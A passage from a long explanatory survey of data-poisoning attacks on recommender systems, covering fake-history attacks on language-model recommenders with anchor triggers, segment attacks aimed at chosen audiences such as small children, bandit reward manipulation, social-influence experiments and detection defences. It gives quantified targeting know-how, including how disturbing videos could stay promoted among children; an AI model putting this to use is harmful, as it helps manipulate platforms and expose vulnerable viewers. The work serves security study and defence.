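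Another result from Guan and colleagues doesn't fit that explanation. When they tested VIP5 on toys with a larger version of its language model, fake histories with the target at a random position put that target in the top 20 for 95% of users. The full attack reached 96%. With the smaller version, the same random histories had reached only 6%. The researchers don't explain the difference. It means that the value of altered content depends on the model and data, and that we can't assume language models make fake behaviour harmless.

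The full attack also worked on MicroLens, a public dataset of short videos with 100,000 users. The share of top-ten lists that included the target rose from zero to about 80%. No test on this dataset used fake viewing alone, so it is unclear how much the fake viewing contributed.

These percentages are much higher than PUDA's, but the tests probably differ in difficulty. On the toys data, the unpoisoned VIP5 placed the right item in its top ten for 22% of users, compared with 8% for SASRec on a dataset of exactly the same size. VIP5 may have ranked a shorter list of candidates, which would also make it easier for a target to reach the top ten. The attack was much weaker with several targets. On the clothing data, the share of users with a given target in their top 20 fell from 72% with one target to 29% with three and 13% with five.

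### Recommenders that generate an item's code

Some of the newest systems use a language model but represent each item as a short series of codes instead of its title. The model predicts the next item by generating its codes one after another. Kuaishou's OneRec works broadly this way. In October 2026, *AlignPoison* tested this kind of recommender against an attacker who could only add fake behaviour, not change any item's text, picture or codes.

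The experiments used a generative recommender built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each fake history ended with an anchor, which the researchers call the trigger, followed by the target. The anchor was a popular item, such as one from a public best-seller list.

The researchers first tested histories with random items before the anchor, comparing them with histories that ended in the target but had no anchor before it. They then tried to choose better opening items by giving the unpoisoned recommender various short histories and checking what it suggested. They preferred openings whose items the recommender often suggested and after which it already ranked the anchor highly.

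The table gives the rise in the target's hit ratio, in percentage points, for top-ten lists. It covers only genuine histories that end in the anchor.

| Data | Random items, target (1% fake histories) | Random items, anchor, target (0.5%) | Random items, anchor, target (1%) | Chosen items, anchor, target (0.5%) | Chosen items, anchor, target (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial goods | 0.1 | 19.9 | 43.3 | 36.7 | 52.4 |
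| Amazon office products | 0.0 | 15.0 | 33.5 | 21.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens short videos | 1.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 23.2 | 23.0 |

Nearly all of the attack's effect came from having fake accounts view the anchor before the target. When they viewed random items before the target instead, the attack had almost no effect on what the model recommended to this audience. In one example from the industrial data, a shopper had looked at cutting oil, an angle gauge and then a digital caliper, which was the anchor. The target, a metal clamp, was not among the model's 50 suggestions before the attack but ranked first afterwards.

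These results confirm that fake sequences can affect predictions for viewing histories they don't match. The fake sequences in the first test opened with random items, so hardly any real history can have contained the same series, yet the link from anchor to target still carried over to real histories.

A tally would have recommended the target to almost everyone who had just visited the anchor, but the neural model recommended it to fewer than half of them, and to about a tenth on short videos. The target would miss a tally's top ten only if ten other items each followed the anchor more often than the target did in the fake histories, which is very unlikely when fake histories make up 1% of the whole dataset.

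Adding more fake histories didn't always help. On short videos, doubling them left the result about the same. On office products, another method, which put popular items before the anchor, raised the hit ratio by 11.5 points with 0.5% fake histories but by only 5.0 points with 1%. If the recommender only tallied viewing sequences, extra fake ones could not lower the target's position. Chance differences between training runs might explain part of the smaller gain, but an attacker still could not rely on the recommender to work like a simple tally.

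Choosing the opening items helped most when the budget was small. On the office-products data, its advantage almost disappeared at a budget of 1%. It also required the attacker to submit any history to the recommender and see what it recommends, which an ordinary video app doesn't allow. On the short-video data, 100 such queries were enough for the attack to achieve nearly its full effect.

The large figures in the table apply to a small audience. If one history in 200 ends with the caliper, a rise of 43 points among those users affects about 0.2% of all users. The hit ratios for the dual-promotion attack cover all users, so its 5.9% on sports goods may reach far more people than a 43-point rise after one anchor.

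### The distance from a live video service

Most of these experiments use Amazon records, in which an "interaction" is typically a product review. Users average about nine interactions in the beauty data that Zhao and colleagues used, and seven in MicroLens. In a history of seven items, the anchor is a large part of the model's input. It may matter less in a history of thousands, like the longest that YouTube's model processes, although a model that gives most weight to the latest video could still respond strongly. None of these experiments tests whether the anchor's effect weakens in longer histories.

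The experiments on the 2020 attack, the dual-promotion attack and PUDA also excluded items with fewer than five interactions. This is normal practice, because a model can learn little about such items, but it leaves out new videos, which an attacker may well want to promote.

The researchers also retrain the recommender on a fixed dataset, but a live platform keeps collecting genuine views after the fake accounts stop. Most of the experiments test a single model, without a separate ranker that would also have to rank the target highly.

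These tests use stored viewing histories rather than live users. Researchers hide the last item in each history, have the model predict it, and check whether the target is on the list of predictions. No one sees the target or decides whether to watch it. On a live service, people who finished video A and ignored the target would add other continuations to the data. If another 1,000 viewers made the same choices as the first 1,000, the tenth most common video in the worked example would have 40 continuations, and the target, still with 25, would drop out of the top ten.

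## Choosing which audience sees the target

To show a video to the parents of small children, an attacker has fake accounts watch it along with other videos that these parents tend to watch and most other people don't. The recommender then offers the target video to genuine users with similar histories. The attacker has to choose the audience indirectly because fake accounts can only watch videos, not specify who should see them.

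Choosing an audience is most direct when a taste defines it. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, August 2005) gives the example of an author who has written a fantasy book for children and would rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books. The author cares about who likes Harry Potter, and the system's records contain that information.

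An attacker may instead care about a trait, such as age, language or region, that taste only partly reveals. Viewing is a good guide to language, since most people who regularly watch programmes in Welsh understand Welsh, but it is a poorer guide to age. In an example from *Spattack*, sellers of dietary supplements look for older people through an interest in medicines and canes, but younger people also buy medicines, and older people buy many other things.

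Named individuals are the hardest to single out. Mobasher and colleagues describe a "favorite item" attack, in which every fake profile combines the target with items that one person likes. They considered it impractical because the attacker has to know that person's favourites and build new profiles for each additional person. Other people with the same favourites may also see the target. Yang and colleagues' test on 25 accounts relied on likes that YouTube displayed publicly at the time.

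### Precision and reach

Reach is the number of people in the intended audience who see the target, and spillover is the number of people outside it who do. Precision is the intended audience's share of everyone who sees the target.

Imagine a country where 1 million households have small children and 9 million don't. A cartoon attracts 70% of the first group and 5% of the second. If everyone who watches the cartoon gets the target, the attack reaches 700,000 intended households and 450,000 others, a precision of 61%. Spillover is large even though few of the other households watch the cartoon, because there are so many of them.

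The attacker could try to reach only households that watch two such cartoons. If watching one is independent of watching the other within each group, the same percentages apply again to the households that watch the first.

| Who gets the target | Intended households | Other households | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers of one anchor | 700,000 | 450,000 | 61% |
| Viewers of both anchors | 490,000 | 22,500 | 96% |
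| Viewers of either anchor | 910,000 | 877,500 | 51% |

The last row matters because a recommender that only counts co-visitations cannot require both anchors. It lists the target beside each one separately, so adding a second anchor reaches more people but less precisely. Requiring both anchors needs a model that learns from longer histories, such as a sequential recommender. With such a model, a more specific context reaches fewer people but also needs fewer fake sequences.

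The 96% figure assumes independence, which real viewing often violates. The other households that watch the first cartoon may belong to grandparents who look after small children, and they probably watch the second cartoon too. If 60% of them do, along with 90% of the intended households that watch the first, the attack reaches 630,000 intended households and 270,000 others. Precision is then only 70%, because the second anchor removes few of the other households.

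These figures also assume that every matching household gets the target. *AlignPoison* expresses an attack's expected effect as the chance that a genuine history ends in the chosen context, multiplied by the chance that the target then appears on the list. If the target appears for 40% of the matching households in both groups, the attack with one anchor reaches 280,000 intended households instead of 700,000, and its precision is still 61%. The popular anchors in *AlignPoison* increase reach but reduce precision, since popular items attract all sorts of people.

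### Segment attacks on film fans

The DePaul University group that described the segment profile in January 2005 later tested it. In *Segment-based injection attacks against collaborative filtering recommender systems*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) argued that attacking users with similar tastes was reasonable in practice. The attacker needs to know only a few items those users like, not the site's rating statistics or any one person's history.

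Mobasher and colleagues used 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 MovieLens users. They aimed the attack at people who had given 4 or 5 out of 5 to at least three of these frightening films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. Each fake profile gave the top score to the target film and to films from this list. The attack worked best when the profile gave every other film the lowest score.

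The low scores help because of how the recommender compares films. It predicts a person's rating of the target from their ratings of similar films. To measure how similar two films are, it subtracts each user's average score from their score for each film, multiplies the two results, adds up the products across users, and scales the total.

A fake profile with four scores of 5 and 96 scores of 1 has an average of 1.16. Subtracting that average turns each 5 into 3.84 and each 1 into −0.16. The profile then adds 14.7 to the link between the target and *Alien*, and subtracts 0.6 from the link between the target and any film with a low score. Fake viewing has no exact equivalent of a low score, because not playing a video is much weaker evidence against it than rating it badly.

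This kind of recommender had largely resisted earlier attacks, but the segment attack changed its recommendations. With fake profiles equal to 1% of users, the segment attack put the target on far more recommendation lists within the segment than the average attack did, although the average attack requires more knowledge of the site. The segment attack had a much smaller effect on users in general. The same pattern appeared with a segment of people who liked Harrison Ford's films.

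Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues found in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that about ten fake profiles raised the target's predicted rating by 0.6 points for the horror fans. The average rating was 3.6 out of 5, so an average film could rise by at most 1.4 points. The effect across all users was unremarkable, so an engineer who checked only the overall average could miss an attack that had a large effect on one group.

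Mobasher and colleagues also varied how strictly they defined the segment, by requiring users to have liked one, two or three of the five films. The effect was larger in the stricter groups, though it was already strong among people who had liked two. The attack raised the target most for people whose tastes were closest to those in the fake profiles, and less for people who shared only some of those tastes.

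The segment's members qualified by liking the same films that the fake profiles used, so the experiment shows that the attack reaches people who behave like the fake accounts. Targeting also depends on how well a set of anchors picks out people with a trait such as age, which the experiment doesn't establish. In the worked example, the 70% and 5% figures supply that information. *Spattack* and *AlignPoison* have the same limit because they also define the audience by the chosen behaviour.

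Accounts can serve as anchors too. The security company F-Secure collected data from Twitter about who retweeted whom, trained simple collaborative filtering models on it, and then added retweets between selected accounts to the data. According to F-Secure's *New research shows how the AI in online recommendations can be manipulated*, a very small number of added retweets could get a chosen account recommended to a small control group. The experiment did not run on Twitter itself, and F-Secure calls its results illustrative because it could not determine how closely its models resembled Twitter's. The results are evidence that the mechanism works on social connections as well as films, but they don't show how many retweets a real campaign would need.

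### Why promotion spills over to other groups

Precise targeting is harder in a recommender based on embeddings, because each video has only one embedding. If the attacker moves it towards one group, its position changes for everybody.

Shams and Leith (2024) studied attacks aimed at a chosen group of users in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*. They generated users resembling those in MovieLens and the book site Goodreads, and sorted them into four clusters by taste. Their attacker knew each cluster's average rating for every item. The fake users gave the target the top score and rated other items that the intended cluster consistently liked more than the other clusters did. At least 90% of the fake users ended up in the intended cluster.

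For a target that nobody has rated, the mathematics is simple. The fake users move the target's embedding in the direction of u_t, the intended cluster's embedding, by some amount c. The predicted rating for a cluster g then rises by

c × (u_g · u_t)

Spillover to cluster g therefore depends on how closely its taste matches that of the intended cluster. If the two had nothing in common, the dot product would be zero and nothing would change for cluster g. If their tastes were opposite, the target would fall for cluster g. But real clusters overlap. In the film data, seven of the ten numbers in the embeddings had the same sign in all four clusters, perhaps because most people agree about many films.

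Genuine ratings change this result, and how they change it depends heavily on who gave them. The table shows how much 100 fake ratings raise the target's predicted rating, on a scale of 1 to 5. The figures are calculated from the embeddings that Shams and Leith publish for the film data.

| Genuine ratings of the target | Rise in the intended cluster | Rise in each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
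| 5 from the intended cluster, none from others | 2.2 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| 250 from the intended cluster, none from others | 0.6 | About 0.4 |
| None from the intended cluster, 5 from each other cluster | 2.7 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| None from the intended cluster, 250 from each other cluster | 2.5 | About 0 |

Genuine ratings of the target weakened the attack on the intended cluster when they came from that cluster's members, but 750 genuine ratings barely protected the cluster when they all came from other people. Shams and Leith prove that a large number of ratings is guaranteed to protect a cluster only if the ratings come from that cluster.

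The other clusters' ratings protected them from the attack, which made it more precise. An attack is therefore most selective when the target is familiar to everyone except the intended audience. Attacks on a video that nobody has watched spill over most to other groups, because no group's ratings hold down its score. In systems that treat not watching a video as weak evidence of dislike, this spillover is probably somewhat smaller.

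Shams and Leith conclude that a simple attack is enough to target a cluster "precisely", but their results support this only for some targets. They write that the attack "effectively fails to be focused on the target cluster" when there are no ratings from other clusters. They also measured changes in predicted ratings rather than recommendation lists, so it is unclear whether a rise of 1.4 points in another cluster would cause the target to be recommended to its members.

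### Trying to keep other people out

*Spattack* treats spillover as something for the attacker to reduce. It concerns federated recommenders, which train on users' devices, and its attacker sends false model updates instead of false views. This gives the attacker more control than a fake viewer has.

The attacker chooses a set of items, and the intended audience is everyone who has interacted with all of them. Each fake device then creates two sets of made-up users, one that likes the chosen items and another that likes random ones. It pushes the two sets' embeddings apart and sends adjustments that raise the target's score for the first set and lower it for the second. The attack also gives less weight to whichever aim it is already achieving.

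In every dataset, the target entered the top five recommendations for the whole intended group. On the larger MovieLens set, with 6,040 users of whom 0.1% were malicious, it also reached 3.8% of everyone else, compared with 32% to 100% for earlier attacks that reached the whole intended group. In top-ten lists, however, the target reached 12% of the other users on that dataset, 38% on the smaller MovieLens set and 58% on data from the games shop Steam.

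Percentages make the attack look more precise than it was, because the intended groups were tiny. In the smaller MovieLens dataset, which has 943 users, the groups appear to have had two to 30 members, depending on how many films the attacker chose. The table converts the results for top-five lists into approximate numbers of people.

| Films that members had to have watched | Intended users reached | Other users reached | Precision |
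|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 of 30 | 93 (10.2%) | 24% |
| 10 | 7 of 7 | 59 (6.3%) | 11% |
| 15 | 2 of 2 | 54 (5.7%) | 4% |

Requiring more anchors lowered precision here, but raised it in the worked example. In that example, a household that watched only one of the two cartoons never got the target, but an embedding model has no such cut-off. Someone who has watched eight of the ten films has an embedding close to that of someone who has watched all ten, and may well get the target too. Lengthening the list of films shrank the intended group much faster than it reduced the spillover.

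An attack can score highly on the measure the researchers used to compare attacks even when most of the people it reaches are outside the intended group. The measure averages the share of the intended group that gets the target with the share of everyone else that doesn't. With ten films, the attack scored 96.9%, although about nine in ten of the people it reached were outside the intended group.

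An attacker could also accept less reach to gain precision. On the larger MovieLens set, an earlier attack, PoisonFRS, put the target in the top-five lists of only 10% of the intended group, but also of only 0.02% of the others, or about one person. It did badly on the combined measure, but might suit an attacker anxious to avoid notice. Someone selling a product might prefer *Spattack*.

### Are small or vulnerable groups the easiest to target?

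One argument for this claim is that small groups leave little data. If few members have watched the target, the attacker has few genuine reactions to outweigh. In a model that counts unwatched videos as weak evidence of dislike, the attacker also needs fewer fake viewers to reach a smaller audience. Another argument is that some vulnerable groups have distinctive habits. Small children watch programmes that few adults would choose, so a few anchors can identify many of their households.

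*Spattack* adds that older people may be more susceptible to manipulative recommendations. This would affect what they do after they see the target, not how easily an attacker can reach them.

High precision is harder to achieve when the intended audience is small. Suppose the attacker wants to reach 10,000 households out of 10 million, and each anchor again attracts 70% of intended households and 5% of others. One anchor reaches 7,000 intended households and almost 500,000 others, a precision of 1.4%. Requiring two independent anchors raises precision to 16%, and requiring three raises it to 73% but cuts reach to 3,430 intended households. A small group may not have three anchors that outsiders rarely watch.

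Fedorova and colleagues explain that a recommender may also fail to learn a small group's taste at all. If the model cannot distinguish the group's members from other users, an attacker cannot use it to single them out.

The size of the intended cluster made little difference in Shams and Leith's main test. They used 100 fake users and increased the cluster from 250 people to 1,000 while keeping the number of genuine ratings of the target fixed, and the effect stayed almost the same. Smaller clusters were easier to move only when the system updated user embeddings but not item embeddings, and that effect was negligible compared with the effect of updating item embeddings. A large group that has never come across the target can therefore be as easy to move as a small one. Small groups may still be easier to move in practice, because they are less likely to have found the target already.

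An audience's shared taste helps an attacker most when the target item matches that taste. *IndirectAD* uses a trigger item because a target far from the audience's interests is hard to promote directly. Even a group with a strong common taste may therefore be hard to reach with an item far from that taste.

These results suggest that small groups can be easy to reach but are hard to isolate. *Spattack* got the target to every member of groups of 30, seven and two, though most recommendations of the target went to other people. This spillover doesn't change what the intended viewers see, but it matters to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. It also means an attack on one group can expose many more people to the same video.

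None of these experiments chose its audience by age or vulnerability, and none included the rules that a platform may apply to children. If a children's service admits only approved videos, fake viewing cannot get an unapproved one recommended there, even if the viewing records link it closely to a cartoon. Age limits work similarly for accounts that the platform knows or believes belong to children. Neither measure covers a child who watches the main service on a parent's account. Such an account's history mixes several people's tastes, which could make it harder to reach through an embedding, but the target would still appear beside the cartoon in a list based on co-visitation.

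## How genuine viewers' reactions prolong or end the promotion

Fake viewing can get a target video recommended to an audience, but genuine viewers largely determine how long the recommendations last. Some scroll past the video and others watch to the end, and the recommender learns from them as it did from the fake accounts. This changes who sees the video next, and the new viewers' reactions influence later recommendations in the same way. The feedback loop can end the promotion or sustain it without further effort from the attacker.

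The attacker may need fake views only at the start if the video holds people's attention, but has to keep adding them for the video to stay visible if it bores people.

### How long 1,000 fake views last

Suppose a platform keeps showing a video as long as viewers have finished it at least 30% of the time. Fake accounts watch the target in full 1,000 times and then stop. Genuine viewers finish it only 10% of the time. After n genuine showings, the platform has recorded 1,000 + 0.1n complete views out of 1,000 + n, so the video stays in circulation while

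(1,000 + 0.1n) / (1,000 + n) ≥ 0.3

This simplifies to 0.2n ≤ 700, so the video gets 3,500 genuine showings before it drops out. To keep it in circulation after that, the attacker has to add two fake views for every seven genuine showings. A million showings would take about 286,000 fake views.

For F fake views, a cut-off of c and a genuine completion rate of g, the number of genuine showings is

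n = F × (1 − c) / (c − g)

| How often genuine viewers finish the video | Genuine showings from 1,000 fake views |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2,333 |
| 10% | 3,500 |
| 20% | 7,000 |
| 25% | 14,000 |
| 29% | 70,000 |
| 30% or more | No limit |

A video that genuine viewers never finish still gets more than two showings per fake view. A video that they finish more than 30% of the time never stops being promoted, because their viewing alone keeps the average above the cut-off.

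If the platform counts only the latest 1,000 showings, each genuine showing pushes a fake one out of the average, and the 10% video stays promoted for about 780 showings instead of 3,500. Fake views should therefore lose their effect sooner in a system that learns mainly from recent data.

Fake views can help even a video that people like to finish, because the platform has to show it to somebody first, and a short trial can go badly by chance. If the platform drops any video that fewer than three of its first ten viewers finish, it will wrongly drop a video with a true completion rate of 40% about one time in six. Fake views before the trial prevent this, and they also help a video that would never have had a trial.

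### Videos that hold attention without pleasing anyone

Completion measures attention rather than approval. A child may watch a disturbing video to the end because it is frightening, or because it looks like the cartoon and the child is waiting for the familiar part. If children finish it 40% of the time, the platform in the example will keep showing it long after the fake accounts have stopped. A dull advertisement with the same number of fake views would soon disappear. The loop therefore favours an attacker with shocking material over one with boring material, as long as the shock keeps people watching. None of the attack experiments measured how often it does.

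YouTube also uses dislikes and satisfaction surveys, which could count against a video that people finish but regret watching. These signals probably work less well for small children, who are unlikely to fill in a survey.

The choice of audience also affects how long the promotion lasts. Suppose children finish the disturbing video 40% of the time and everyone else finishes it 10% of the time. The average stays above 30% only if at least two thirds of the showings go to households with small children. In the earlier cartoon example, one anchor gave a precision of 61%, which makes the average completion rate about 28%, and 1,000 fake views lead to about 40,000 genuine showings. Two independent anchors gave a precision of 96%, which raises the average to 39%, and the video stays in the recommendations indefinitely.

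If a platform predicts each person's reaction separately, fake viewing needs less precise targeting to keep a video in children's feeds and out of adults'. The platform would stop showing the video to adults because of their reactions, but keep showing it to children because of theirs.

### Algorithms that test options as they go

Many services decide what to keep showing with bandit algorithms, which are less crude than a fixed cut-off. These algorithms keep testing options and favour whichever gets the most clicks or other rewards. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

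One common method, ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average reward but occasionally picks one at random, and does so less often as time passes. Another, the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + 3σ × √(log t / N)

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option, and σ reflects how much rewards vary. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the algorithm tries the option and grows very slowly while the algorithm ignores it, so even an option with a poor record gets another chance eventually.

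*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker can exploit both methods. The attacker does nothing when the algorithm shows the target, but when it shows a rival, the attacker lowers the recorded reward enough to keep the rival's average safely below the target's. The algorithm then shows the rival less and less often, so the attacker rarely has to act again.

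The total amount by which the attacker changes rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it is roughly twice as large over 100 million rounds as over 10,000. In a simulation with two options, ε-greedy chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without it. UCB chose the worse option in 156 of ten million rounds without the attack and in all but two with it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) later reduced the total change needed to attack UCB to the square root of that logarithm.

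The attack needs little manipulation because it lowers the rivals' rewards. Jun and colleagues point out that an attacker who instead raises the target's rewards has to do so nearly every time the algorithm shows the target, so the total manipulation grows in direct proportion to time. The 10% video in the completion example has the same problem.

Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, derived a limit on what this kind of promotion can achieve when items can change only their own rewards, as when a restaurant gives away free dishes to get better reviews. With a large enough budget, the number of times UCB shows an inferior item is at most about three times the budget divided by the gap between its true average reward and the best item's. If people click on the item 20 percentage points less often than on the best one, 1,000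 extra clicks produce at most about 15,000 showings, and doubling the extra clicks doubles that limit. Ordinary bandit algorithms are therefore fairly robust to sellers who inflate their own results, provided that nobody can lower the best option's rewards.

### Adding fake clicks instead of changing real ones

The attacker in Jun and colleagues' experiments sees every choice the algorithm makes and the genuine reward that follows, and can change the reward by any amount before the algorithm learns from it. On a real platform, that would require access to the systems that record or transmit clicks, which fake accounts don't provide.

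Suppose a rival has had 100 showings and 60 clicks, and the attacker wants to reduce its click rate to 10%. To do this by altering a single record, the attacker would have to enter the next reward as about −50, which is not a valid entry in a click log. With fake accounts, the attacker would need 500 extra showings without a click. However, fake accounts may be able to add records about any option at any time, while the attacker in the 2018 work could alter only the reward for the option just shown.

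In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoided impossible rewards by designing attacks that work when each reward is either a click or no click. They extended these attacks to algorithms that rank a list of items. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) also ruled out altering genuine feedback. Their attacker can only add records, each with a reward that a real user could have given.

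The attacker waits until a rival has had a certain number of genuine showings, then adds enough fake minimum-reward records to push the rival's average below a cautious estimate of the target's. UCB's rule for testing options then keeps it from showing the rival. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with high probability, UCB won't try the rival again for a period that grows exponentially with the rival's number of records.

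In a test on ten films from MovieLens, with the least popular as the target, UCB chose the target in 99.68% of a million rounds. With the settings used, the attack on each of the nine rivals began after 346 genuine showings, and these showings account for nearly all of the rounds in which UCB did not choose the target. When the same fake records were added at random times instead, UCB chose the target in only 0.02% of rounds. This is probably because the best films already had long genuine records by then, which the same number of fake records could barely change.

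A video platform would be harder to manipulate with fake clicks than this experiment suggests. The attacker has to suppress every rival that people like better than the target, which is feasible with nine films, or on a page that chooses between ten headlines, but not with millions of videos. Zeng and colleagues also left out filtering, user identities and collaborative filtering, so they used one set of averages for everybody.

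Their attack also relies on the suppressed rivals receiving little further genuine feedback. If people keep finding a rival at a steady rate outside the recommender, their reactions dilute the fake records, and the number of fake records needed may again grow in proportion to time. Viewers can find popular videos through searches, subscriptions and links from friends, so suppression should last longest for items that people find only through the recommender.

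### When viewers cannot correct the mistake

In the completion example, people's lack of interest eventually ended the promotion of a bad video. But *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which an inferior item keeps its place even though genuine customers would prefer another.

Suppose a shop ranks two products and its customers look only at the top one. Fake users arrive early, click on the worse product and ignore the better one until the shop ranks the worse one first. Real customers then click on it less often than they would have clicked on the better one. The shop can't detect this because nobody looks at the better one, so the error can last indefinitely.

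Golrezaei and colleagues prove that ranking methods based on UCB can fail in this way even when the number of fake users grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of customers. For a million customers, the square of the natural logarithm is about 190, though the number of fake users in the proof may be a constant multiple of that.

How long a promotion lasts depends on how viewers react to the target video and on what the platform learns about the videos it displaced. Video platforms show many videos at once, which gives displaced videos more chances to recover, but an obscure video that loses its place may get hardly any further views.

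Golrezaei and colleagues also designed ranking methods that limit the damage. If the platform can estimate the number of fake users, it can use that estimate to widen its margin of uncertainty about every product, and rank one product permanently above another only when the evidence exceeds that margin. It then loses some clicks compared with always showing the best ranking. That loss grows in proportion to the number of fake users, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of time. If the platform has no estimate, it can run several learning processes side by side that sample customers at different rates. The processes that sample the fewest customers learn more slowly but also encounter the fewest fake users, so their conclusions are safer, and the platform uses them to correct the other processes.

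*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) divides an item's records into blocks and estimates its click rate from the share of blocks in which most records are clicks. A small number of fake records can change the majority in only a few blocks. The method learns as efficiently as the best ordinary one when there are no fake records, and the extra loss from any fake records is at most proportional to their total size multiplied by the number of items. In tests on data from Yelp, MovieLens and Last.fm, it lost 97% fewer clicks over 40,000 rounds than an ordinary method, and 92% fewer than an earlier robust one.

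A guarantee of this kind prevents a small early attack from doing damage forever, so the attacker has to keep adding fake views to keep reducing the platform's clicks. But no method can remove the damage completely. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) cites a proof that, for bandits that describe each option by a set of features, the loss must grow at least in proportion to the amount of corruption.

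The guarantees also depend on what the attacker can observe. According to Zeng and colleagues, researchers studying robust bandits typically assume that the attacker can't see the algorithm's choice before corrupting the feedback. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker who alters rewards to promote a chosen option can control any bandit algorithm whose average loss per round shrinks towards zero. It describes defence against such promotion as an open problem.

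### Does false popularity become real?

In the bandit models, each person reacts only to the item itself. Real people also respond to signs of what others like, which could turn false popularity into genuine popularity.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this with 12,207 people who listened to songs by unknown bands in an online music market and could download the ones they liked. Participants could see how many times each song had been downloaded. After the songs had accumulated genuine counts, the researchers inverted them, giving the least popular song the most popular song's count, and so on through the list. Later participants saw the false counts, and their own downloads added to them.

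For most songs, the false popularity partly came true. Songs that the inversion had raised did better than they otherwise would have, and songs that it had lowered did worse. But the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) help to explain why quality still mattered. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, they reanalysed data from a related music market with about 14,000 users and separated the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. Popularity influenced only the decision to try a song. If video viewers behave the same way, false popularity will persuade them to start a video but not to finish it, and a system that rewards completion will eventually drop videos they dislike.

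Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, made a much smaller change on a website where people share and discuss news. Over five months, they randomly chose 4,049 of 101,281 new comments to get a false up-vote and 1,942 to get a false down-vote, and left the rest alone. The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it if it had a false up-vote than if it had been left alone, and false up-votes raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to MIT News. False down-votes had no lasting effect, because other users compensated with extra up-votes. False up-votes raised the ratings of comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not of those about economics, IT, "fun" or general news.

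Both experiments tested the effects of visible popularity, not a recommender that learns from hidden records. Fake viewing that changes only those records would not have these social effects.

An experiment on Reddit, where votes also determine what people see, comes closer to the feedback loop. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) sampled 93,019 new posts between September 2013 and January 2014. They randomly gave each post one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote, and checked its score four days later. Not counting the added vote, an up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average and made a post about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. A down-vote lowered the final score by 5%.

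A few posts have enormous scores, which makes these averages uncertain, but the differences remained statistically significant when Glenski and Weninger removed the top 1%. Unlike in the 2013 experiment, a false up-vote brought comments no significant gain, and a false down-vote reduced their final score by 37%, so other users did not reliably correct the down-vote. The added vote changed both a post's visible score and its ranking on Reddit, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

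## Detecting fake behaviour and limiting its influence

Platforms and researchers defend recommenders in four main ways. They make fake activity expensive or give untrusted accounts less weight, they find and remove fake accounts, they train models that false data cannot easily shift, and they prove a limit on the damage a given number of fake accounts can do.

### Making influence expensive

The simplest defence is to limit how much one account can contribute. In the earlier co-visitation example, a target video needed 45 fake co-visitations to appear beside its anchor. One account can supply all 45 if the service counts every replay, but the attacker needs 45 accounts if the service counts each pair of videos only once per account. This limit would also make the recommender ignore most of the evidence from genuine repeat viewing, such as small children watching the same two cartoons over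 and over.

A service can also give less weight to accounts it has little reason to trust, such as new or anonymous ones. In the matrix factorisation example, 21 fake viewers were enough to put an unseen target on the audience's lists. If a new account counts for a tenth as much as an established one, n new accounts raise the target's score to 0.1n / (0.1n + 5), and the attacker needs 201 of them. Genuine newcomers also lose nine tenths of their influence on what other people see.

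Both measures depend on accounts being hard to get. TikTok (2024) forbids using automation to register or run accounts in bulk. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* that TikTok's US service prevented nearly 65 million spam accounts and removed more than 14 million fake ones. Stopping an account at registration protects a recommender better than removing it later, because the account never produces any viewing for the recommender to learn from.

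TikTok (2024) states in its April guidelines that it removes fake likes and followers when it becomes aware of them. However, correcting a public count doesn't correct a model that has already learned from the false activity. If a platform trains its model on each day's data, a fake view discovered a week later has already affected the model. The platform then has to retrain from an earlier version or wait for genuine viewing to outweigh the false record.

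### Finding fake accounts

Detectors look for patterns in the behaviour of one account or a group. *IndirectAD* gives examples of both. Some models analyse the sequence of a single user's actions. Others treat users and items as a network and rate an account as more suspicious if it is connected to suspicious accounts. *IndirectAD* acknowledges that its own attack could leave an unusual pattern of this kind, because the same trigger and target occur together in the fake profiles.

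Huang and colleagues tested a detector against their attack on deep recommenders, using the small MovieLens dataset. They calculated five features from each user's ratings. One measures how far the user's scores are from each film's average, with more weight on films that few people have rated. Another is the gap between the user's top score and their average score for everything else. They trained a classifier on the features of 300 genuine and 300 fake users and used it to produce a list of suspects. They then treated any film that more than four suspects had given the top score as a probable target, and cleared every suspect who had not given the top score to any of these films.

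The table shows the results when fake accounts equalled 5% of genuine users. Before any attack, the target's hit ratio was 0.25%.

| Attack | Genuine users wrongly flagged | Fake accounts missed | Target's hit ratio after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random profiles | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.20% |
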